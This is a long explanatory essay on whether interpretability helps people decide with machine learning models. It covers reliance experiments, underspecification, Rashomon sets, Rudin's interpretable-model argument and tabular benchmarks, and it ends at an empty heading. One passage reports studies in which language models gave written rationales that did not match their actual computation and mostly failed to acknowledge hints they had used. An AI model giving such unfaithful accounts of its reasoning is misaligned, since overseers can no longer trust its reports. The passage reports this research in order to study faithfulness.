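# Does interpretability improve decisions made with machine learning?

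## What is claimed, and what counts as a better decision

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To predict which borrowers will default, a bank collects records of past loans and their outcomes, then runs a training procedure that searches for a formula, called a model, to reproduce those outcomes. Doctors, judges, loan officers and scientists now consult such models on questions that people used to settle on their own.

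Interpretability is the study of how machine learning models reach their outputs. Much of the interest in it rests on the claim that people who understand a model will make better decisions than people who know only that it scores well. The usual argument for this claim, given in the chapter *Importance of Interpretability* of Christoph Molnar's textbook, is that a single metric such as accuracy describes most real tasks incompletely. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report growing concern among researchers in the field that much of the work has had little practical effect. They propose judging it by the decisions that people make because of an insight into a model and would not have made otherwise.

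### Training for a score

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training procedure goes through a collection of examples repeatedly, comparing the model's output for each example with the known answer and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developers then run the model on a test set, which consists of cases kept out of training, and report its average performance, such as the share of cases it gets right. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that common scores of this kind need only the predictions and the true answers, so they don't measure how the model reached its predictions.

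Ordinary training also does not reward a model for reaching its predictions in a way that people can follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes opacity to this, because the standard procedure optimises for prediction and so does not create intermediate quantities that a person could read and that the prediction depends on. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A large neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, can have billions of parameters, none of them labelled. This problem is separate from secrecy, since engineers with full access can print every parameter and still not know what the model has learned from its data.

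### Ways of understanding a model

One way to avoid the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how inputs produce its output. Examples include a short decision tree and a credit score that adds points for five facts about the applicant. Lipton gives a strict test: a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model's type is a poor guide to whether it passes this test. A linear formula with thousands of inputs fails, as does a very deep tree, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow than either.

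The alternative is to train whatever model performs best and explain it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method after training. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. For a refused loan, it might give a large negative score to missed payments and a small positive one to income. For images, software displays the scores as a heatmap. SHAP is a widely used method that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes as its example. SHAP's scoring rule comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff among players. Other post-hoc explanations don't use scores. Some show similar past cases, such as earlier tumours that resemble the one being diagnosed. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered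 the output, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been somewhat higher.

Language models can also give written rationales, which are reasons in ordinary language for their answers. A rationale reads like a report of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

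An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce its output. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate, but not every internal step. They also report tests in which experimenters inserted an answer into the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem, but the results still show that a fluent rationale may not be faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but too unclear to help the doctor who has to read it.

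A further approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies the network's internals. Behavioural tests record a model's outputs, and attribution methods estimate which inputs matter. Mechanistic researchers look for the computation that turns inputs into outputs. They test a proposed mechanism by intervening, for instance by switching off one internal component and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This usually requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders often lack. Many studies in this area assume that understanding the mechanism makes a system safer. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested.

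### Three decisions that understanding might improve

The most familiar decision is whether to follow or override a single prediction. Loan officers, doctors and judges make this decision, usually under time pressure and with other information available. Success means that their final decisions are right more often or, where some mistakes are worse than others, do less harm. Liking the explanation, or trusting the system more after reading it, does not count as success.

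A different group decides whether to release or repair a model: developers, the engineers who install it, auditors and regulators. They judge how the model behaves across all the cases it will handle. They most fear a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. An explanation helps them if it exposes a fault that was not visible in the test score, or if it points to a repair that keeps working in use. Orgad and colleagues add that the repair should beat ordinary remedies, such as further training or better instructions to the model, and leave unrelated abilities intact. An explanation does harm if it makes a faulty model look sound, or if it raises false alarms that waste effort or keep a useful model off the market.

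Some people want to learn about the world from a model. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites an interview study in which one participant wanted to use a model that predicted surgeons' future performance to find out what makes a surgeon good. Researchers have also extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player, and taught them to grandmasters. Scientists, managers and policymakers make decisions based on lessons like these. Such decisions succeed when the lesson is true outside the model, for example when a new treatment works or a player who adopts the idea plays better.

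For that purpose, even a faithful explanation can mislead, because a model may predict well from associations that are not causes. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Either weight describes its own model correctly, but a health service that read the positive one as causal would draw the dangerous conclusion that vaccination raises flu risk. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about attribution scores, most of which measure association relative to a chosen set of reference data. They estimate causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy.

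Evidence about one of these decisions therefore transfers poorly to the others. If an attribution shows that a loan model relies heavily on postcode, that may be all a developer needs to rebuild the model, but a loan officer still does not know whether a particular applicant will repay. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people decide individual cases, and it explicitly excludes debugging and auditing from that argument. However, the same person may be involved in more than one kind of decision. Suresh and colleagues object to sorting people's needs by job title because a doctor or a member of the public may be the first to notice an error that requires repair.

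### Measuring help with a single prediction

Experiments on following or overriding a prediction can compare people who work unaided, people who see the model's prediction without an explanation (the prediction-only condition), and people who see the prediction with an explanation. If the group with explanations does better than the unaided group, the prediction alone may account for the improvement, since a person who copies a good model will improve without reading the explanation. Only a comparison with the prediction-only group isolates what the explanation adds.

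Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested all three conditions (no aid, prediction only, and prediction with explanation) on 300 people recruited online. Participants judged either whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a defendant would reoffend, and the explanations were short if-then rules. On the income task, both groups that saw predictions were more accurate than the unaided group, but adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers note that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have credited the gain to the explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled many such studies and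 found the same broad pattern, with a small additional gain from explanations.

Accuracy alone does not show how people used a model's advice. Overreliance means following a model's prediction when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Discernment is how much more often a person follows right predictions than wrong ones. All three can change while accuracy stays the same. In an invented example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the model is right in 80. With only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong prediction gets the case right.

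| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| All predictions accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Discernment | 87.5% − 50% = 37.5 points | 95% − 80% = 15 points |

With the explanation, the person accepted twelve predictions they would otherwise have rejected, six of them right and six wrong. Reliance therefore rose and discernment fell by more than half, but accuracy did not change. A study that reported only accuracy would show no effect, while one that reported only agreement with the model would show a large effect, which might be presented as a success.

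Accuracy can rise even when discernment does not improve. If the person with the explanation had accepted 76 right predictions and only 12 wrong ones, 84 decisions would have been correct, but discernment would have fallen from 37.5 points to 35. When a model is usually right, a general increase in agreement with it raises accuracy. Something like this may have happened in the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations in ordinary language raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people successfully overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The researchers caution against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

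Another question is whether the person should be involved at all. Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. In the invented example, the model scores 80 by itself and the pair scores 80 in both conditions, so there is no complementary performance, however well or badly the person would have done unaided. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found it in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where participants judged whether beer reviews were favourable. Unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time, a difference well within chance, so the explanation added no measurable benefit.

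Plain counts of overreliance and underreliance also have a weakness, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identify in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The counts don't separate how often a person follows the model from which cases the person follows it on. Suppose a person accepts 76 of a model's 80 right predictions and 18 of its 20 wrong ones, and so gets 78 cases right. Following the model every time would have given 80, which suggests that the person relied on it too little. Yet 18 of the person's 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong predictions, which suggests that the person relied on it too much. The person's problem was choosing which predictions to reject, since four of the six they rejected were right.

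Guo and colleagues therefore measure the two losses separately. They count reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the model's, because when the two agree, it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the model. This requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments, 20 of which obtained this answer by asking participants to respond before seeing the model's advice, then letting them change their minds. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish good judgement about the advice from simple compliance with it.

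## Why good average performance does not show that a problem is understood

A test score is an average over the cases that developers collected, on a measure that they chose. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need interpretability when they have specified the problem incompletely, so that the measure leaves out part of what they want. An engineer can't list every situation that a self-driving car must handle safely, and a lender can't list every way in which a credit model might discriminate, so neither can train or score a model directly on the missing requirement. But if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound.

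Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can calculate how far off an estimate of a missile's position is likely to be, and the same goes for a model trained on few examples or with poor sensors. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has measured, because nobody has written down what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. More records of the same kind would improve its cholesterol estimates but would not make it account for patients who stop taking their pills.

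They expect to find incompleteness in four other situations. Scientists can't define in advance what would count as new knowledge. Safety engineers can't list all the ways a complex system may fail. Ideas of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully. And two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways nobody has worked out.

The argument does not cover every model. Software that sorts post or helps aircraft avoid collisions works without providing explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this where mistakes do little harm or where long use has shown the system to be reliable. They also note that researchers have turned some notions of fairness and privacy into formal criteria, which developers can check without interpreting the model. They conclude that explanations are one way to make gaps in a specification visible. They support this conclusion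 with reasoning and examples rather than an experiment in which people found such gaps.

Lipton had traced the demand for interpretability to a similar mismatch, between a model's test score and the consequences of using it. Some aims are hard to express as a number. For example, a hiring system should pick productive people and also be ethical and lawful. In other cases conditions change after training, sometimes because the model is in use. A crime forecast may be accurate and still send police to neighbourhoods that they already patrol too heavily.

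Lipton also warns against treating interpretability as good in itself. If trusting a model only means being confident that it performs well, a good enough record should be enough, and an explanation would serve no purpose. But people may reasonably want to know more, such as which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people also fail, they lose nothing by handing over control, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, it may be worth supervising even when its average performance is excellent.

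### What an average leaves out

A model's total error rate is the average of its error rates on each group of cases, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Suppose that a model is wrong 2% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of cases, and 60% of the time on a group that makes up the other 5%. Its total error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 1.9% + 3.0% = 4.9%, so its accuracy is 95.1%. The small group accounts for about three-fifths of the mistakes.

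If the second group grows to 30% of cases, total error becomes 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 60% = 19.4%, and accuracy falls to 80.6%. The model and its error rate within each group have not changed. A hospital might see a drop like this after opening a clinic in a district with older patients. The table compares this model, A, with two other invented ones.

| | Error in large group | Error in small group | Accuracy if small group is 5% | Accuracy if small group is 30% |
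|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 60% | 95.1% | 80.6% |
| Model B | 4.9% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Model C | 1% | 75% | 95.3% | 76.8% |

A developer who looks only at the original test score can't tell A from B and would choose C, which is the worst of the three once the mix of cases changes. Anyone who records the groups can report a separate error rate for each, but someone must first suspect that the groups differ. If the cases that the model gets wrong share a feature that nobody recorded, such as the make of scanner, these error rates will not reveal it.

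### Equal scores, different behaviour

The same training procedure can produce models like A and B. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting parameters.

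Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of a shortcut that any high-scoring model has to use. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they consider cancerous, a model must use the ink to get the best possible score, so every model trained well on those pictures will share the fault. With underspecification, a sound model with an equally good score may exist, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

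A standard model of epidemics shows how this happens. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started.

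Epidemiologists choose between the forecasts using outside evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious. The model itself is transparent, with three short equations and two parameters that have plain meanings. But someone who understood all of it would still need to know more about the disease to tell which forecast to believe.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real genetic data. They built 1,000 simple linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people the researchers classed as non-British, and a model's rank on the first test was only weakly correlated with its rank on the second (0.135,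 where 1 would mean identical rankings). A standard method of choosing the variants had a slight advantage on the British data but none on the other group.

The researchers then studied large neural networks for images, language and medical records. For example, they trained 50 copies of one image classifier, changing only the random seed, and all scored about 75.9%. In every application, models with matching scores differed on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary score does not cover. They mainly recommend testing explicitly for the behaviour that an application requires. The evidence for underspecification is therefore a reason not to rely on one average, and it supports better testing at least as directly as it supports interpretability.

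### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

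To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it a little training on new tasks and examined how it generalised. One task was to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers then took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each set. The program found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three did not include distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the search itself did not cause the wrong formulas.

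The result was milder for the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to do well at the task it was scored on.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the original study encoded positions. It had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied ordinary coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the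 ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and the force less well. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly, and the dimensions less well.

The Keplerian network, which was given more of the past, also predicted better than the Newtonian one, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing by score would therefore pick it. That would be the right choice for forecasting planets but a poor one for predicting where a spacecraft will go after firing its engines, since ellipses fitted to past positions contain no information about the engines. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the underlying law will work in situations quite unlike its training data.

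Neither study shows that people need to look inside a model to discover such a gap. Vafa and colleagues relied on behaviour alone, partly because a network may not use a quantity that researchers can read from its activity. That objection applies to Liu and colleagues' readings of force and ellipses. Both teams also knew the right answer beforehand, whereas a scientist hoping to extract an unknown law from a model would have no known formula to compare it with.

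### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The spacecraft example illustrates a general problem. A predictive model estimates what usually happens to cases with certain characteristics under existing practice, but someone choosing an action needs to know what would happen if they changed one of those characteristics. A characteristic's association with an outcome can have the opposite sign to its effect on that outcome.

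Suppose a telephone company calls customers to persuade them to stay. The calls cut the cancellation rate from 60% to 40% among unhappy customers and from 10% to 5% among contented ones. But the company mostly calls customers who seem unhappy.

| | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy customers | 360 of 900 cancel (40%) | 60 of 100 cancel (60%) |
| Contented customers | 5 of 100 cancel (5%) | 90 of 900 cancel (10%) |
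| All customers | 365 of 1,000 cancel (36.5%) | 150 of 1,000 cancel (15%) |

If the company's records don't show who was unhappy, an accurate model will correctly predict a higher risk for customers who received a call. A manager who took this to mean that calls drive customers away would stop making them, and cancellations would rise from 515 to 700. Lipton gives a similar example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because they had received more aggressive treatment.

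As with Lipton's model of flu risk, a faithful explanation would not correct the manager, because it would describe how the model works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes this from how the world works. To learn the effect of calling, the manager would have to compare similar customers or, better, decide at random whom to call. Lipton suggests that an interpretation can supply hypotheses for such experiments. A manager who notices the odd association may ask how the company chooses whom to call.

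People can also change a model's inputs without changing the outcome it predicts. Lipton describes borrowers who improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits. A higher limit lowers the ratio of their debt to their available credit but doesn't make them more able to repay. As more borrowers do this, the ratio becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

### Whether testing could do the job instead

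If average scores mislead, better tests may be a more direct remedy than explanations. The philosopher Alex John London has made the best-known case for this view in medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both, because patients got better. London concludes that developers should validate a model's performance carefully. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer a simpler but less accurate model without assurance of an offsetting benefit to patients.

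Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues more generally that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Because those aims can often be met in other ways, Krishnan says, it is a mistake to treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem when interpretation is only one possible solution. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, defend interpretability, but one of their examples fits Krishnan's argument. Researchers discovered that a commercial algorithm applied to millions of Americans' health care was biased against Black patients.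 They used large, detailed data sets and did not see how the algorithm worked. Yoon and colleagues plausibly reply that seeing its reasoning would have made the work much easier, but the work was still possible without it.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, while developers retrain and update their models. Given underspecification, a retrained model with the same test score may behave differently, so a successful trial of one version is limited evidence about the next. A hospital could repeat the trial after every update, but trials are slow and expensive.

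Hatherley and colleagues object that accuracy does not guarantee better health, because the benefit depends on how doctors respond to a model's output. A less accurate model that doctors understand might do patients more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. This is a sound reason to measure more than accuracy. It also supports the kind of trial that London's comparison with drugs suggests, because a trial that measures patients' health would include the effects of doctors' responses. Whether doctors respond better to models they understand is an empirical question, and Hatherley and colleagues show only that they might.

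A more serious problem for London and Krishnan is that tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that, for complex tasks, the whole system is "almost never completely testable". Breaking down errors by sex and age will not expose a fault linked to the make of scanner. Clinical trials can catch failures that nobody anticipated, because they record bad outcomes whatever the cause, but only if the failure occurs during the trial. If a model fails dangerously in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no such case. A trial also can't reveal failures that affect only the kinds of patients it did not enrol.

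Examining a model has a similar limit, because someone has to recognise the fault. A doctor may notice that a model lowers its risk estimate for patients with a disease known to be dangerous, but may miss a harmful pattern that looks reasonable. Examination can still help by suggesting a test that nobody had planned. Yoon and colleagues want people to look for errors inside models in addition to rigorous validation, not instead of it. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

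### When an interpretation counts as a test

An interpretation must be reliable to show something that a score can't. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three conditions. The interpretation must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment on the model could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the finding holds on inputs unlike those first examined. It must also be predictive, meaning that it can be used to predict how the model will behave in untested cases.

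They illustrate the conditions with a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for doctor needs a gender, and chooses the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. Researchers find one unit in the network that is active whenever the program makes this choice. The unit might detect doctors, which would mean the program assigns gender by profession, or it might detect men, which would not be a sign of bias. Both explanations fit every training example, just as two versions of the epidemic model fit the same early case counts. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, can show which is correct. A researcher who accepted the first convincing explanation without this test could be wrong about whether the program is biased.

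Present methods fall short of this standard. Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three conditions:

- Attention maps, which display how much weight a network gives to each part of its input, fail all three.
- Probes, which try to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, are reproducible, but the other two conditions are in doubt. Liu and colleagues used probes to find force and ellipses in the orbit network.
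- Concept bottleneck models, which have to make predictions by way of concepts that experts have labelled, give falsifiable interpretations but not predictive ones.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, each meant to stand for one concept, fail on reproducibility. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

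These grades are the researchers' own judgements from earlier studies. A method that fails in general may still produce a particular claim that passes. For example, a bottleneck model's predictions from knee X-rays improved markedly when specialists corrected the concepts it had identified.

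## Benchmark comparisons of interpretable and opaque models

If methods for explaining complex models are unreliable, developers could instead use models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not rely on opaque models with post-hoc explanations, because such explanations are bound to be wrong in some cases and an interpretable model often predicts just as well.

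### Why a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin is discussing explanations that are simple models built to imitate a complex one. If the imitation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so it must differ somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the original's output in one case in ten, and a judge or doctor usually can't tell which cases those are.

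An imitation can also match a model's predictions but use different variables to make them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

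The argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which claim only that a particular change to the input would change the model's decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. The lender can check this by rerunning its model with the lower debt. If the model approves the loan, the explanation is true, even though it doesn't reproduce the whole model. Rudin objects that the smallest change needed may differ from one applicant to another, which limits the usefulness of such explanations but doesn't make them false.

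Rudin's other objections concern the use of COMPAS in practice. It requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. The COMPAS score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it.

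### The rule list and the credit competition

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She makes this claim most strongly for tabular data, in which each case is a row and each column has a plain meaning, such as age or income. Her main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
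- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that a rule list found by an algorithm called CORELS had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS minimises the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did so for these data in under a minute.

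The comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of large neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is complicated. Experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it. The result is still a good reason not to buy a secret score when a free one performs as well.

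A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO was a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the FICO data.

Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. The most accurate models it found were simple. Benchmarks usually fix the data in advance, so they don't measure the gains from using interpretation to improve the data.

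### The Rashomon set

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers a theory of why accurate simple models might be common. It starts from the Rashomon set, the collection of models that perform almost as well as the best one. The set is named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

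R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

Suppose loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 21% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues treated having many models that score equally well as a hazard, because training may return a bad one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also saw an opportunity, because developers can search those models for one they can read.

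A large Rashomon set, the set of models whose loss is within θ of the best model's loss L(f*), doesn't guarantee that a simple model is among them. The theorem requires two further conditions. First, the losses of any two models a distance δ apart must differ by at most Kδ, for some constant K. Second, every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within distance δ. The simple model near the best one then has a loss of at most L(f*) + Kδ, so it belongs to the set whenever Kδ is no greater than θ. If K = 2 and δ = 0.004, its loss exceeds the best model's by at most 0.008. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate regions that each contain a simple model, so developers have more simple models to choose from.

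Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of these conditions are hard to verify for real data and methods. As an easier check, they suggest running several different kinds of algorithm. If all of them perform about the same, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

Noise in the outcomes makes this more likely, according to Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Outcomes in medicine and criminal justice are often noisy. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime, for example, may depend on whether they find a job. The argument has four steps:

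1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model would be wrong on 10% of cases without noise, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. Its error rate becomes 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and performance on new cases.
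3. Analysts notice the gap when they test models on data held back from training, and they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of all models come close to the best one. The researchers found this in 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

The argument depends on how much data there is. In the researchers' formula, the gap in the second step shrinks as the number of training cases grows, so a complex model trained on enough cases may still find patterns that a simple one misses. A model can also be simpler than the alternatives but still too large to read. Where there is little noise, as when experts label clear photographs of birds, the argument is no reason to expect a simple model to do well.

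### Recent benchmarks on tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex models on a widely used collection of data sets.

The strongest interpretable models today include generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each input and add the results, so a reader can see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but less accurate when the outcome depends mainly on combinations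 of many inputs.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, people lose by avoiding opaque ones. It cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), a comparison focused on additive models, as strong evidence that interpretable models need not be less accurate.

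Opaque models have also improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 data sets selected from 1,053. Boosted trees, which combine many decision trees so that each corrects earlier errors, still performed well. The best neural networks equalled or beat them when the researchers tuned each model and averaged several versions of it. A combination of all the models, which nobody could follow by hand, did better than any single model.

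On small data sets, tabular foundation models did best. These neural networks are trained in advance on many tables and make predictions for a new table by taking its labelled records as input. One of them, TabPFNv2, beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 data sets within its limits, which include a maximum of 10,000 training cases. This matters for Rudin's argument because additive models had seemed especially competitive on small data sets.

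However, the TabArena ranking doesn't show how many decisions would change. It uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that one model should beat another on about 91% of data sets. A win counts the same whatever its margin. Erickson and colleagues also excluded data whose patterns change over time and did not construct new inputs from the existing ones, which they say could alter the ranking. Rudin's team had improved its predictions for the New York grid by constructing better inputs.

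Some researchers are trying to combine interpretable and opaque models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model produces the curves of an additive model. The foundation model is opaque, but people can read the curves it produces.

### Images, text and medicine

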